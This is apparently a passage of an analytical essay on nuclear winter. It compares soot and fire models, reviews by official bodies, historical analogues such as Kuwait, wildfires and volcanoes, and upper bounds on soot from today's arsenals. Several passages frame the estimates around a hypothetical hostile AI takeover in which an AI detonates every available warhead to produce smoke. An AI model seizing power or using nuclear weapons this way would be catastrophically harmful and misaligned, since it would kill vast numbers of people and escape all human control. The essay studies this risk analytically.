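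The total depends heavily on how long the fire burns. If the fire with 720 kilograms per square metre had kept making soot at the same rate for four hours, the 0.4 Tg would have become about 2.7 Tg, more than half the Rutgers-Colorado figure. This is a rough calculation, and Reisner's group would argue that the later smoke stays low, but they did not simulate the later hours to check.

Toon et al. give the energy of city fires as a reason to expect the later smoke to rise. They calculate that the Hiroshima fires released more than 1,000 times as much energy as the bomb released as heat. They assumed 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre. The National Academies cite an estimate of only 39, but even with that figure the fires would have released about 300 times as much energy as the bomb. The height the smoke reaches therefore depends much more on how the city burns over several hours than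 on the explosion.

### Other fire simulations

*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) modelled the same war. It came from a third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which also designs American nuclear weapons. The group simulated individual smoke plumes with a weather model, then fed the resulting soot into a global climate model. The news site ZME Science reports that, in the simulations, fires in dense urban areas cooled the world by 1 to 1.5 degrees, while suburban fires had little or no effect.

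Different assumptions about how much fuel there is to burn explain much of the dispute. The Los Alamos group simulated a burning suburb and found almost no effect on the climate, while the Rutgers-Colorado group assumed dense cities and found a serious winter. Wagman's group could reproduce either outcome by changing the amount of fuel. Because Wagman's group also works at a weapons laboratory and found that severe cooling was possible, it is hard to dismiss the Los Alamos result as the bias of a weapons laboratory.

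The National Academies also mention a 2021 study by Redfern and colleagues, which used the same weather model with a fire-spread component added. Toon co-wrote it, so it isn't independent of the Rutgers-Colorado group, but it simulates how the fire spreads and how high the smoke rises instead of assuming them.

In their 2022 paper *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found that in dry air, the plume from even a fierce fire loses its buoyancy before it reaches the stratosphere. When the surrounding air is moist, the plume draws in water vapour, and the heat released as the vapour condenses carries the plume much higher.

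This considerably strengthens Robock's objection. The Los Alamos group found that very little soot rose above 12 kilometres, but they had left out a process that could have carried it there. The soot might still not reach that height, because every plume that gets this extra lift contains a cloud, and the National Academies call the removal of soot by rain and cloud "a major unknown". Toon's estimate that 80 percent of the soot would escape removal rests mainly on studies of forest fires, whose smoke often contains so many particles that the cloud's droplets stay too small to fall as rain.

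### How much there is to burn

The figure of 11 tonnes of fuel per person fits the old German cities. The part of Hamburg that burned had about 20,000 people per square kilometre, which at 11 tonnes each gives 220 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Estimates from surveys and fire engineers range from 120 to 470. But a recent study of Washington, D.C., which the National Academies cite, found between 3 and 38 tonnes per person, depending on the kind of district.

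It fits India much less well. In the early 1990s, surveyors measured the contents and structure of homes in the Indian city of Kanpur and found fuel equivalent to about 30 kilograms of wood per square metre of floor. At that density, 11 tonnes per person would require about 370 square metres of floor for every resident, and even the discounted figure of 5.5 tonnes would require more than 180. No crowded Indian district has close to this much housing, so nearly all the fuel would have to be in shops, warehouses, factories, vehicles and fuel tanks.

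Toon et al. had some evidence of this problem. They used carbon emissions to estimate how much people own, which put India at 16 percent of the rich-country level and Pakistan at 10 percent. Applying those percentages would bring the soot from the whole war below 1 Tg. They reasonably thought this was too low, because city dwellers are richer than the villagers who pull down the national averages. They also pointed out that Indian offices hold about as much fuel as British ones, at 19 kilograms per square metre of floor. A ten-storey office block would therefore hold 190 kilograms per square metre of ground it covers, well above what a firestorm needs, although the surrounding streets and yards would lower the average.

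Dense business districts might support a firestorm, but a fuel load of 350 kilograms per square metre across 650 square kilometres of Indian cities looks much too high. For the India-Pakistan war, 5 Tg of soot is better treated as near the upper end of what could happen than as a forecast.

American cities vary just as widely. One set of surveys puts the average American urban area at 14 to 21 kilograms of fuel per square metre, about half of what a firestorm needs. Another study, from the 1980s, estimated 230 to 630 kilograms per square metre in the centres of typical cities and 70 to 180 in the ring around them. Whether an American city would burn like Hamburg or like the Atlanta suburb therefore depends heavily on where the bomb explodes and how far its fires spread.

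### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies published the most thorough review of these questions in June 2025. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how much soot any of its four war scenarios would produce. The National Academies say working out the scenarios' consequences was beyond the study's scope. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, a report on the public launch, describes the main message as a need to better understand the "realm of possible outcomes" and concentrate less on extreme cases.

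The review is still useful because it compares each study's assumptions with measurements, and it finds several of the Rutgers-Colorado numbers high. The Rutgers-Colorado studies assume that each kilogram of fuel produces 20 grams of soot. That is more than 2.6 times the 7.68 grams that a recent survey of measurements recommends for burning buildings, and about 40 times the average for forest fires. Using 7.68 grams would reduce the standard 5 Tg of soot to 1.9 Tg.

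That correction may be too large. In Toon's mixture, petroleum, plastic and asphalt make up 17 percent of the fuel but produce about 60 percent of the soot. A house fire includes some plastic but no oil depot, and measurements of burning oil from the Deepwater Horizon spill gave 39 to 53 grams of soot per kilogram burned. A city's figure depends on how much oil is stored there and whether the fire reaches it.

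The committee also notes that many studies assume every explosion starts a mass fire, which it considers unlikely. It was not aware of any climate study that had applied the usual tests for a firestorm. If only half the fuel burned, as several older studies assumed, the 1.9 Tg would fall further, to about 1 Tg.

The committee also criticizes the Los Alamos study as a guide to real cities. It says that turning all burned fuel into soot is a worst case for the fuel loads Reisner chose, and that existing models of how fires start and spread are often inadequate for intense urban fires. It also gives a reason why the argument about firestorms might matter less than both groups have assumed. Scientists once thought that smoke from a conflagration, in which wind drives a moving front of flame, stayed too low to affect the climate. Recent models suggest that smoke reaching only the middle or upper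 part of the weather layer can sometimes rise into the stratosphere by self-lofting.

In the committee's view, scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, and know much less about the fires and about how people would respond. The National Academies warn that reasonable assumptions about how smoke behaves can lead to "vastly different outcomes for the same scenario". Their main recommendations follow from this:

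- Map what there is to burn in cities around the world, including what buildings are made of and what they contain.
- Measure the smoke from real urban and suburban fires, including the organic carbon that most nuclear winter studies leave out.
- Join fire models to models of the atmosphere that include moisture, clouds and rain.
- Run climate models with a range of smoke heights, instead of picking one.
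- Have several teams simulate the same cases and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

The last of these would probably help most to settle the disagreement. The two groups have never published simulations of the same city with the same fuel, so nobody knows yet how much of the difference comes from their models and how much from the choice of Atlanta.

### The United Nations panel

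A second official review is under way. The UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war in December 2024. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says the panel will report to the Assembly in 2027. Unlike the National Academies, the panel must cover radiation as well as climate, health, farming and the world economy. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, the panel has 21 experts, and 144 countries voted for it. Britain, France and Russia voted against.

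The panel does not appear to have published any interim findings about soot. Its chair, the physicist Ana María Cetto Kramis, described its task at an event in April 2026, but Pugwash's *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"* (2026) reports no results from the panel. The panel consulted governments and outside experts in New York that month (Human Rights Now, *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II*, 2026). UNODA's *Session Program* lists a session in Geneva in September.

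It has also asked for written contributions. One, *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, draws on advice from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters and covers the state of nuclear winter research and its open questions.

Other experts met at a workshop in Stockholm in June 2026, while the panel was working. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) says that large amounts of soot would bring severe cold, less rain and damage to fisheries, "in line with past modelling". The two groups already agree on what would happen if the soot reached the stratosphere.

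### From South Asia to a war between the United States and Russia

A takeover scenario is more likely to involve the largest arsenals than a hundred small bombs. For a war on that scale, *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008) estimated 180 Tg of soot from 4,400 explosions averaging 100 kilotons each, which is more warheads than all countries now have deployed. Later work by the same group uses 150 Tg.

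Los Alamos does not appear to have published a full simulation of a war between the United States and Russia. The closest work is described by Hess, who reports that Reisner simulated 100-kiloton explosions over Los Angeles and Chicago and could not produce a firestorm in either city. Some relevant work may be secret, since the National Academies' committee began by reviewing computer models of nuclear smoke that required access to classified information. When Eos, a science magazine, asked Reisner about a Rutgers-Colorado study of a war between the United States and Russia, he said that the effect of a nuclear exchange on the climate was still unresolved.

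Some writers on AI and nuclear risk have been less cautious. Ladish, for example, relied mainly on Reisner's work when he doubted the Robock group's predictions for a full-scale war. Reisner's result is for a hundred 15-kiloton bombs, and applying it to a full-scale war requires assuming that several things stay the same.

The fuel assumption is the easiest of these to defend. Although an Atlanta suburb doesn't represent Karachi well, it is a fair model for much of urban America, and a large bomb would burn a wide area of suburbs.

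Toon et al. report that fires wider than about 10 kilometres can push smoke deep into the stratosphere by themselves, while narrower ones mostly leave it lower down. A 15-kiloton bomb that burns 13 square kilometres makes a fire about 4 kilometres across. Toon et al. say that a 150-kiloton bomb could ignite 100 square kilometres, a circle about 11 kilometres across. Modern long-range warheads are powerful enough to start fires wider than 10 kilometres. But a wide fire also needs enough fuel to push smoke that high, and Los Angeles and Chicago may not have had enough in Reisner's simulations.

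The stratosphere also starts lower in the north, at about 11 kilometres at the latitude of Hamburg compared with 16 to 19 over India and Pakistan. Smoke that rose to 12 kilometres would therefore reach the stratosphere over a northern European or Russian city, but not over Karachi. But sunlight is weaker in the north, especially in winter, so it would lift the smoke less.

Finally, there would be many more fires. Hess reports Reisner's own estimate that it would take attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities in one region to affect the climate significantly. A war between India and Pakistan would barely reach that number. A war between the United States and Russia could easily exceed it if they aimed at cities, though the National Academies expect more of the targets to be outside cities.

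The Rutgers-Colorado figure of 180 Tg also needs correcting. If the war involved 2,000 explosions instead of 4,400 on the same mix of targets, the figure would fall to 82 Tg. Using the measured rate of soot production from burning buildings reduces that to 31 Tg, and assuming that only half the fuel burns reduces it to about 16 Tg. Each of these corrections is debatable, and aiming fewer weapons at cities would lower the result further. But 16 Tg is still three times the amount that produces years of worldwide cooling in both groups' climate models. To avoid that cooling, nearly all the smoke would have to stay low in the atmosphere, and the Los Alamos evidence that it would comes from narrow fires in dry air.

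## What oil fires, wildfires and volcanoes show

Nobody has observed a nuclear winter, but cities have burned in war, smoke from oil wells and forests has darkened whole regions, and volcanoes have dimmed the sun over most of the planet. Each of these events tests only one or two steps in the sequence from a burning city to a failed harvest, and both sides of the dispute have drawn stronger conclusions from them than the evidence supports.

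### Cities that burned in the Second World War

The nearest cases are the city firestorms of 1943 to 1945, which followed conventional bombing at Hamburg and Dresden and a nuclear explosion at Hiroshima. A nuclear explosion does not always start a firestorm. Nagasaki had none, which *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes to where the bomb exploded and the local conditions. One firestorm from two bombs is far too little evidence to estimate how often a modern warhead would start one.

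The records of the smoke are poor because no aircraft sampled it for soot and there were no satellites. A later analysis of a photograph put the top of the cloud over Hiroshima at about 16 kilometres, rather than the 8 or so that researchers had long assumed. The stratosphere begins at roughly 16 kilometres over southern Japan in August, so the fire from one small bomb may have put some smoke into it. But a photograph can't show how much soot the top of the cloud held, or how much the black rain had already washed out.

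If burning cities cool the planet, one might expect 1945 to have been cold. American bombers burned 461 square kilometres of 69 Japanese cities between February and August that year, about a third of the area that would burn in the hypothetical war between India and Pakistan. Applying the range of fuel estimates for Hiroshima to all 69 cities, with the Rutgers-Colorado group's figures for soot and black rain, gives:

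461 km² × 39 to 160 kg/m² × 0.02 × 0.8 ≈ 0.3 to 1.2 Tg

If 5 Tg of soot cools the world by 1.25 degrees Celsius, and cooling is proportional to soot, these fires would have cooled it by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 degrees. The true figure would be lower, since many of the fires were not firestorms and probably left their smoke low in the atmosphere. The global average temperature naturally varies by about that much from year to year, and wartime temperature records are unusually bad. Robock and a colleague searched them in 2018 and could not formally detect any cooling from the smoke. The lack of detectable cooling in 1945 is therefore evidence against an effect much stronger than the one Robock's group predicts, but it doesn't show whether their prediction is right.

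### Kuwait in 1991

Sceptics like to cite the Kuwaiti oil fires, because Carl Sagan made a public forecast about them and it failed.

In November 1990, three months after Iraq occupied Kuwait, King Hussein of Jordan warned that carbon dioxide from burning oil fields would speed up global warming. Sagan expected cooling instead. On 22 January 1991, as the first wells began to burn, he told the television programme Nightline that the effects would be "very similar to the explosion of the Indonesian volcano Tambora in 1815" (Zimmer 1992, in Discover magazine). Tambora's eruption led to what Americans called the year without a summer.

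Sagan argued in an opinion piece for the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the fires would put up much less material than Tambora had, and not as high, but that the particles would be much darker, so about the same amount of sunlight would get through. He warned that one night of frost is enough to destroy the Asian rice crop. His colleague Richard Turco estimated that a month of burning could release three million tonnes of black smoke into the upper atmosphere. Stars and Stripes (1991) reported that both men expected the disruption to be far less serious than a nuclear winter.

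According to Against the Current's *A Hard Rain's Goin' to Fall* (1991), a study for the Pentagon argued that the smoke would not rise far enough to cool the Northern Hemisphere measurably, while Sagan thought spring sunshine would loft it. The physicist Fred Singer debated Sagan on Nightline and later wrote for the Independent Institute that the smoke "rained out after a few days".

Iraqi troops damaged or destroyed 749 wells, storage tanks and refineries as they retreated from Kuwait in February 1991, and 610 of these caught fire. *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (Hobbs and Radke, 1992) reports measurements from two research aircraft that May and June, when the fires were burning about 4.6 million barrels of oil a day.

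Near the fires, the smoke behaved much as Sagan had predicted. It absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sunlight in parts of the Persian Gulf. Bahrain, about 400 kilometres away, had its coldest May in 35 years, some 4 degrees below normal. The effect on the rest of the world was probably insignificant. The Dallas Morning News article *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) observed that King Hussein and Sagan had both been wrong.

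One reason was that the fires made only about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, a twentieth of some worst-case predictions. They emitted 12,000 tonnes of particles a day in total, including a good deal of salt from the oil wells. At that rate, a month of burning would produce 0.36 million tonnes of particles, about an eighth of Turco's figure.

In their 1990 work on nuclear winter, Sagan and his colleagues assumed that burning petroleum gives off 30 to 100 grams of soot per kilogram. Hobbs and Radke measured only 3 to 6 grams in the combined smoke from Kuwait. Oil in a bombed city would probably burn in pools, which give off more soot, and two burning pools in Kuwait gave 16 and 28 grams. If the oil, plastic and asphalt in the Rutgers-Colorado group's city fuel gave off as little soot as the Kuwaiti pools, the group's overall figure of 20 grams per kilogram would fall to between 11 and 13. But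 two pools are a small sample, and the Deepwater Horizon measurements were higher.

The other reason was that the smoke stayed low. The aircraft never found it above about 6 kilometres, even 1,600 kilometres downwind, and the stratosphere there begins at about 13. The wells together gave off roughly 300 gigawatts of heat, about five times as much as one estimate for the Hiroshima firestorm. But they burned as hundreds of separate fires scattered across the desert, and none was strong enough to push its smoke through the stable layers of air that cover the region. Sunlight warmed the smoke at a rate of about 25 degrees a day around noon, and Hobbs and Radke saw some of it rise as a result, but not very high. The particles were also unusually good at seeding clouds, so rain would have removed them within days.

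This evidence counts heavily against Sagan's forecast but only partly against nuclear winter. Other scientists had correctly predicted that smoke from fires this weak would stay low, and the same physics sends smoke from a large, intense fire much higher. But Kuwait gives good reason to doubt that sunlight will heat smoke near the ground enough to lift it into the stratosphere, which weakens the case that wind-driven fires could cause a nuclear winter without becoming firestorms. The mistaken forecasts also overestimated both how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise, and both errors made the danger look greater.

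### Thunderclouds made by wildfires

A very hot forest fire can create its own thundercloud, called a pyrocumulonimbus, which carries smoke far higher than the fire could alone. Two outbreaks of these clouds provide the best evidence on self-lofting.

Fires in British Columbia on 12 August 2017 put about 0.3 Tg of smoke at a height of 12 to 13 kilometres. In *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere*, Yu, Toon and colleagues used satellites to track the smoke as it climbed to 23 kilometres within two months. It stayed detectable for more than eight months.

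Researchers estimated how much of the smoke was soot by simulating the plume with different proportions of soot and comparing the results with its actual rise. The simulated smoke reached 18 kilometres with 1 percent soot and 25 kilometres with 5 percent. The best match was 2 percent, or about 6,000 tonnes of soot. In a simulation without heating from soot, the smoke drifted towards the pole and sank out of the stratosphere.

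The Australian bushfires at the turn of 2020 were bigger. Khaykin, Legras and colleagues (2020), in *The 2019/20 Australian wildfires generated a persistent smoke-charged vortex*, estimate that the fires put 0.4 ± 0.2 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, along with about 27 Tg of water. Another estimate is 0.9 Tg of smoke, of which 2.5 percent was soot. One patch of smoke formed a spinning bubble 1,000 kilometres wide, which held together for three months, travelled 66,000 kilometres and rose to an altitude of about 35 kilometres. The US Naval Research Laboratory also tracked the plume as it rose from 15 kilometres to more than 31 in less than two months, according to Science News' *Smoke from Australian fires rose higher into the ozone layer* (2020). Most of the smoke, however, stayed in the lower stratosphere.

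The smoke had a small effect on climate, but it was measurable in the stratosphere, which warmed by 0.7 degrees according to Scimex's *Aussie bushfires linked to largest stratospheric warming in 3 decades*. Khaykin and colleagues calculate that in February 2020 the smoke reduced the energy reaching the ground by about 1 watt per square metre, averaged over the world under clear skies. Clouds would roughly halve that reduction. Even without clouds, it is only about half a percent of the sunlight that normally reaches the surface, so any cooling there would be hard to distinguish from ordinary weather.

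Toon and Robock both worked on the Canadian smoke study, and they read it as confirming a central part of their theory. Toon says in *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019), a university press release, that scientists had predicted this kind of rise in the 1980s but had never observed it. A typical warhead in their group's scenarios puts about 0.05 Tg of soot into the air, eight times as much as the Canadian fires, so its smoke should rise further. Khaykin's separate team then observed self-lofting in the stratosphere in the Australian case too.

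Sceptics reply that the amounts of soot were tiny. The 5 Tg in the India-Pakistan scenario is about 800 times what the Canadian fires put up and more than 200 times what the Australian fires did. The wildfires therefore can't show how much 5 Tg would cool the ground, but the difference in scale is no reason to doubt self-lofting, since more soot absorbs more sunlight.

They also reply that these plumes were wet. Reisner's group argued in 2019 that fire-driven thunderclouds are exceptional, and that applying evidence from them to burning cities requires further research. This is a better objection, because the cloud had already lifted the smoke 12 kilometres or more before sunlight began to lift it further. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights* reports simulations of the Australian fires, which confirm that heat and moisture from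 the fire helped to determine how high the plume rose. More recent simulations suggest that such clouds form abruptly once a fire gives off more than 50 kilowatts of heat per square metre. Estimates for Hamburg are around 70 kilowatts, which would be enough, but one for Hiroshima is only 20. Since Hiroshima's cloud apparently still reached 16 kilometres, the threshold probably depends on local atmospheric conditions.

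The satellites could measure only the smoke that reached the stratosphere, so nobody knows what share of the soot rained out on the way up, which is the figure the Rutgers-Colorado and Los Alamos groups most need. The Australian fires burned some 58,000 square kilometres of forest that season, about 45 times the area that would burn in the India-Pakistan war, but put only about 0.02 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. They can't be used to forecast the effects of a war, because a forest has less fuel than a dense city and makes less soot per tonne, and these fires were spread over months. But they do show that burning a huge area isn't enough to put a lot of soot into the stratosphere, and that the fires also have to be intense and happen in the right weather.

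The Canadian smoke faded about 40 percent sooner than a standard model predicted, because chemical reactions destroyed the organic matter that made up most of it. This gave the Rutgers-Colorado group a reason to adjust its models, and Toon said that the cooling in a nuclear winter might be somewhat shorter than models had predicted. But the organic matter still survived for months, whereas most nuclear winter studies assume that it vanishes quickly. Aircraft sampling of wildfire smoke found extremely thick organic coatings on the soot, according to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Towering Wildfire Clouds Are Affecting the Stratosphere, and the Climate*. City smoke should contain much less organic matter per tonne of soot, so it may age differently.

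### A model in which most of the soot falls out

In December 2025, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues published a preprint, *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, that cast doubt on how much soot would loft itself after a larger war. They used a Canadian climate model that nobody had applied to nuclear war before. In their simulations, they spread 12 to 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia, starting on 1 January and at about the same height as in earlier studies. These amounts bracket the corrected estimate of 16 Tg for a 2,000-warhead war.

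More than two thirds of the soot fell out in the first year, compared with less than a third in earlier simulations. The amount above about 15 kilometres peaked at 2.0 Tg in the 12 Tg case and 5.2 Tg in the 24 Tg case. Doubling the soot therefore put about 2.6 times as much in the region where it lasts longest, as expected if darker smoke lofts itself better.

| Soot injected | Change in global temperature, first summer | Average change, years 6 to 15 |
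|---|---|---|
| 12 Tg | +0.36 °C | −0.17 °C |
| 24 Tg | −0.10 °C | −0.62 °C |

The brief summer warming is odd, but the later cooling matters more. In this model, 24 Tg has about the same long-term effect as 5 Tg had in Robock and colleagues' 2007 simulations.

Robock refereed *Unexpected land-surface warming* and, in the public reviews, asked for major revisions. He suspected that the model left soot in the upper part of the weather layer without lofting it or raining it out, and he asked why the soot disappeared so much faster than in previous work. The other referee doubted the explanation for the warming and pointed out that the results for 12 and 24 Tg came from only three runs each.

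Cheung and colleagues replied in April 2026 that the model did loft and remove soot. Soot that reached the stratosphere took three to four years to fall to 37 percent of its peak, which is within the published range of two to eight years. They accepted that the fairly low top of the model's atmosphere might limit lofting. They attributed the warming to heat radiated down from the hot smoke layer, an effect that extra water vapour strengthened over dry regions.

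The wildfires suggest that this model may understate lofting. The Australian smoke rose so far because it stayed in a compact, dark bubble. Cheung and colleagues spread their soot evenly across two enormous countries, which diluted it from the start, whereas smoke from burning cities would begin as separate, concentrated plumes. They also set their simulated war in January, when northern sunlight is weakest. Both wildfires happened in the local summer, so they don't test how soot would behave after a winter war. Until several models have run the same case, the cooling from 10 to 25 Tg is less certain than the close agreement about 5 Tg would suggest.

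### Volcanoes

Volcanic eruptions help show how the weather changes when the sun dims and how people cope with it. They don't help with questions about fire and smoke, because they put their material straight into the stratosphere.

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991, while the Kuwaiti wells were still burning. It sent up between 15 and 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, which turned into tiny droplets of sulphate that dimmed the sun. Climate modellers at NASA correctly predicted that the world would cool by about half a degree. Sagan's forecast for the Kuwaiti smoke was badly wrong, but the NASA group had the great advantage of knowing how much material was already in the stratosphere. Sagan had to guess how much smoke would get there, as anyone forecasting a nuclear winter must.

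Sulphate is an imperfect substitute for soot. It mostly reflects sunlight, while soot absorbs it, so sulphate heats the surrounding air much less and does not loft itself the way soot does. Sulphate falls to about 37 percent of its initial amount within about a year of an eruption, while soot takes six to nine years to fall that far in the main simulations of the India-Pakistan war. Soot also has a stronger effect on the climate for its weight. A volcanic winter is usually over before the oceans have cooled much, so volcanoes are a poor guide to a winter that lasts a decade.

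The 1815 eruption of Tambora was several times larger than Pinatubo's and struck a much poorer world. The average global temperature fell by only about half a degree, but the drop was far larger in western Europe and New England in the summer of 1816, with frosts in the growing season. Sagan wrote that agriculture failed from Newfoundland to the Caribbean. Grain prices soared in Europe, hungry people rioted, and typhus spread in Ireland. In what is now Indonesia, tens of thousands died, mostly of hunger and disease after ash ruined their fields. A small drop in the average temperature can evidently cause great suffering, because crops depend on the coldest nights and not on the yearly average. But the world's population, then about a billion, kept growing.

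### Did Toba nearly end humanity?

Toba, on Sumatra, erupted about 74,000 years ago and threw out dozens of times as much magma as Tambora. In the 1990s some researchers proposed that a volcanic winter then cut humanity to a few thousand people. If so, the eruption would be the closest known precedent for human extinction by a darkened sky.

The evidence since then has mostly gone against this idea. In southern India, archaeologists found similar stone tools above and below the layer of Toba's ash. Mud from the bottom of Lake Malawi in East Africa contains glass from the eruption but no sign of severe cooling. People lived at Pinnacle Point, on the South African coast, throughout this period and seem to have done well. In north-western Ethiopia, people responded to a drier climate by catching more fish. Human genes do suggest that our ancestors were once few, but small groups leaving Africa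 can explain much of the lost diversity. The low numbers also seem to have lasted far longer than any volcanic winter.

Human survival of the Toba eruption is somewhat encouraging, but nobody knows how cold it got. Estimates from climate models range from a couple of degrees of cooling to more than ten. If the cooling was severe, people with stone tools survived something like the worst nuclear winter, at least for a few years. If it was mild where they lived, they never faced such conditions. The African evidence fits mild cooling better, so Toba is a stronger argument against the claim that humans nearly went extinct than for human resilience. There is also a selection effect, since nobody would be around to study an eruption that had killed everyone.

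The table lists the steps that each event tests.

| Event | Step it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| City firestorms, 1943–45 | Whether cities burn as firestorms, and how high the smoke goes | Some do; Hiroshima's cloud reached about 16 km, but nobody measured its soot |
| Kuwait, 1991 | Soot from burning oil; rise of smoke from weak, scattered fires | Less soot than expected; smoke stayed below about 6 km |
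| British Columbia, 2017 | Self-lofting | Rose from 12 to 23 km; detectable for more than 8 months |
| Australia, 2019–20 | Self-lofting of a larger plume; dimming | Rose to about 35 km; slight dimming at the ground |
| Pinatubo, 1991 | Cooling from a known amount of material | About half a degree, as predicted |
| Tambora, 1815 | Harvests after a small cooling | Crop failures and regional famine |
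| Toba, about 74,000 years ago | Human survival after a very large eruption | People survived in Africa and probably India; cooling unknown |

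## How much smoke existing weapons could make if used for that purpose

Military planners choose targets to win a war or to deter one, and the smoke is a side effect. They often assign several warheads to the same area, which can burn only once. In the late 1980s Brian Bush, Richard Small and colleagues studied a hypothetical Soviet attack on 3,030 American targets and found that these made up only 348 separate sites. The Rutgers-Colorado group later calculated that such an attack would make about 21 Tg of soot. An attack on cities with a third as many weapons and a fifteenth of the explosive power would make 28 Tg.

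A hostile AI might want to produce smoke, so estimates for ordinary wars could be too low for a takeover scenario. But the number of warheads and the amount of burnable material in the world limit how much smoke any attacker could produce.

### The 150-teragram case

Most studies of a full-scale war assume 150 Tg of soot. In *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007) chose this amount partly because it was in the middle of a range of 20 to 290 Tg that Turco and others published in 1990. They thought using the entire world arsenal, then more than 20,000 warheads, would produce roughly that much.

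Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, kept the 150 Tg figure but used it for a much smaller war, with 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each. Toon's group had estimated 180 Tg for that war, and Coupe and colleagues rounded it down to allow for more soot washing out in the rain. The 150 Tg figure is a convenient standard case rather than a measured maximum, since studies have used it for two wars that differ almost fivefold in the number of warheads.

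In the 2019 simulation, the world was 9.5 degrees Celsius colder a year after the war. Sunlight at the surface stayed below 40 percent of normal for three years.

### Warheads and fuel

The estimate of 180 Tg from 4,400 explosions comes to 0.041 Tg per warhead. At that rate, today's arsenals would produce:

4,012 deployed warheads: 164 Tg

9,745 warheads in military stockpiles: 399 Tg

12,187 warheads in total: 499 Tg

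The largest figure includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement and more than 5,700 others in storage. Crews would have to take the stored warheads out and fit them to missiles or aircraft during a nuclear war. An AI that could use only the deployed warheads would produce about as much soot as the standard scenario assumes.

More powerful warheads would raise these figures. Coupe and colleagues note that the average American or Russian long-range warhead has a yield above 100 kilotons, and the Rutgers-Colorado group assumes that burned area grows in proportion to yield. But wider fires reach areas with less to burn, as do additional explosions. In the group's calculations for very large attacks on single countries, between a quarter and a third of the explosions produce half of the soot.

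That would make 499 Tg too high, except that the 4,400-warhead war left most of the world's countries untouched, and their cities hold fuel too. The total stock of fuel gives a separate check. Roughly 4.5 billion people live in towns and cities. If each has the 11 tonnes of burnable material that the Rutgers-Colorado group estimates for rich countries, and all of it burns:

4.5 billion × 11 tonnes × 0.02 × 0.8 ≈ 790 Tg

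The last two numbers are the group's usual assumptions about how much soot each tonne of burned material produces and what share of that soot is not washed out by rain. About four fifths of these people live in poorer countries, where the group thinks people may own half as much flammable material. Adjusting for this lowers the total to about 480 Tg.

The two methods give similar answers, partly by luck, and about 500 Tg is a reasonable upper limit on the Rutgers-Colorado assumptions, more than three times the standard case. Forests hold much more fuel than cities, but the Australian fires burned an enormous area and put very little soot into the stratosphere.

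### The range of estimates

The 500 Tg figure requires complete burning everywhere, which is very unlikely. If a 15-kiloton bomb burns 13 square kilometres, a 100-kiloton warhead burns about 87, and all 12,187 warheads would burn 1.06 million square kilometres. Even if this area included every town and city on Earth, its fuel would average only 28 to 47 kilograms per square metre, depending on how much people in poorer countries own. A firestorm needs about 40 kilograms per square metre. An attacker with so many warheads would soon run out of dense city centres, and many of the remaining fires would be in places that could barely support a firestorm.

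The corrections that follow from the National Academies' review, which are to use the measured rate of soot from burning buildings and to assume that half the fuel burns, reduce the estimate from 499 Tg to about 96 Tg.

The Los Alamos simulations lead to a much lower figure. In the Atlanta suburb, each 15-kiloton bomb burned about 37,000 tonnes of fuel. At 20 grams of soot per kilogram, that is 740 tonnes of soot. Scaling up to 12,187 warheads of 100 kilotons each gives about 60 Tg. Rain removed 78 percent of the low-lying soot within two months in those simulations, and removing the same share here would leave 13 Tg. When Reisner's group raised the fuel load to the minimum for a firestorm, the soot roughly doubled, which would raise the amount left after rain to 26 Tg.

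| Assumptions | Deployed warheads only | Every warhead in existence |
|---|---|---|
| Rutgers-Colorado | 164 Tg | 499 Tg |
| Rutgers-Colorado, with measured soot rate and half the fuel burned | 31 Tg | 96 Tg |
| Los Alamos, minimum fuel for a firestorm | 9 Tg | 26 Tg |
| Los Alamos, suburban fuel | 4 Tg | 13 Tg |

The bottom two rows are a rough extrapolation that Reisner's group has not made. They could be too low, because they are based on 40 minutes of narrow fires in dry air, and larger warheads would start wider fires that send smoke higher. They could also be too high, because soot that survives two months of rain has not necessarily reached the stratosphere. The middle of the table is more believable than either end. If it is right, a deliberate attempt to make smoke with every available weapon might produce somewhat less than the 150 Tg that the best-known simulations assume for an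 ordinary nuclear war.

In *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for philanthropists, Ruhl (2023) warns that any forecast of the climate after a nuclear war is extremely uncertain, because it is unclear how much soot the fires would release and how it would reach the stratosphere. An AI would face the same uncertainty and could not test a nuclear winter before starting one. If Reisner is right, the war might cause hardly any cooling.

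### Why cooling grows more slowly than soot

Cooling grows more slowly than the amount of soot. Robock and colleagues simulated 50 Tg and 150 Tg of soot and found that the smaller amount caused nearly half as much cooling as the larger. They explain that once soot has blocked most of the sunlight, additional soot has little left to block.

Each additional amount of smoke blocks less sunlight than the same amount before it, because it lets through about the same fraction of the light that remains. In the 2019 study, 150 Tg of smoke let through 30 to 40 percent of normal sunlight over the first six months. If the figure is 35 percent, another 150 Tg would let through about 35 percent of what remains, or 12 percent of the original. The second 150 Tg would therefore block 23 percent of normal sunlight, compared with 65 percent for the first.

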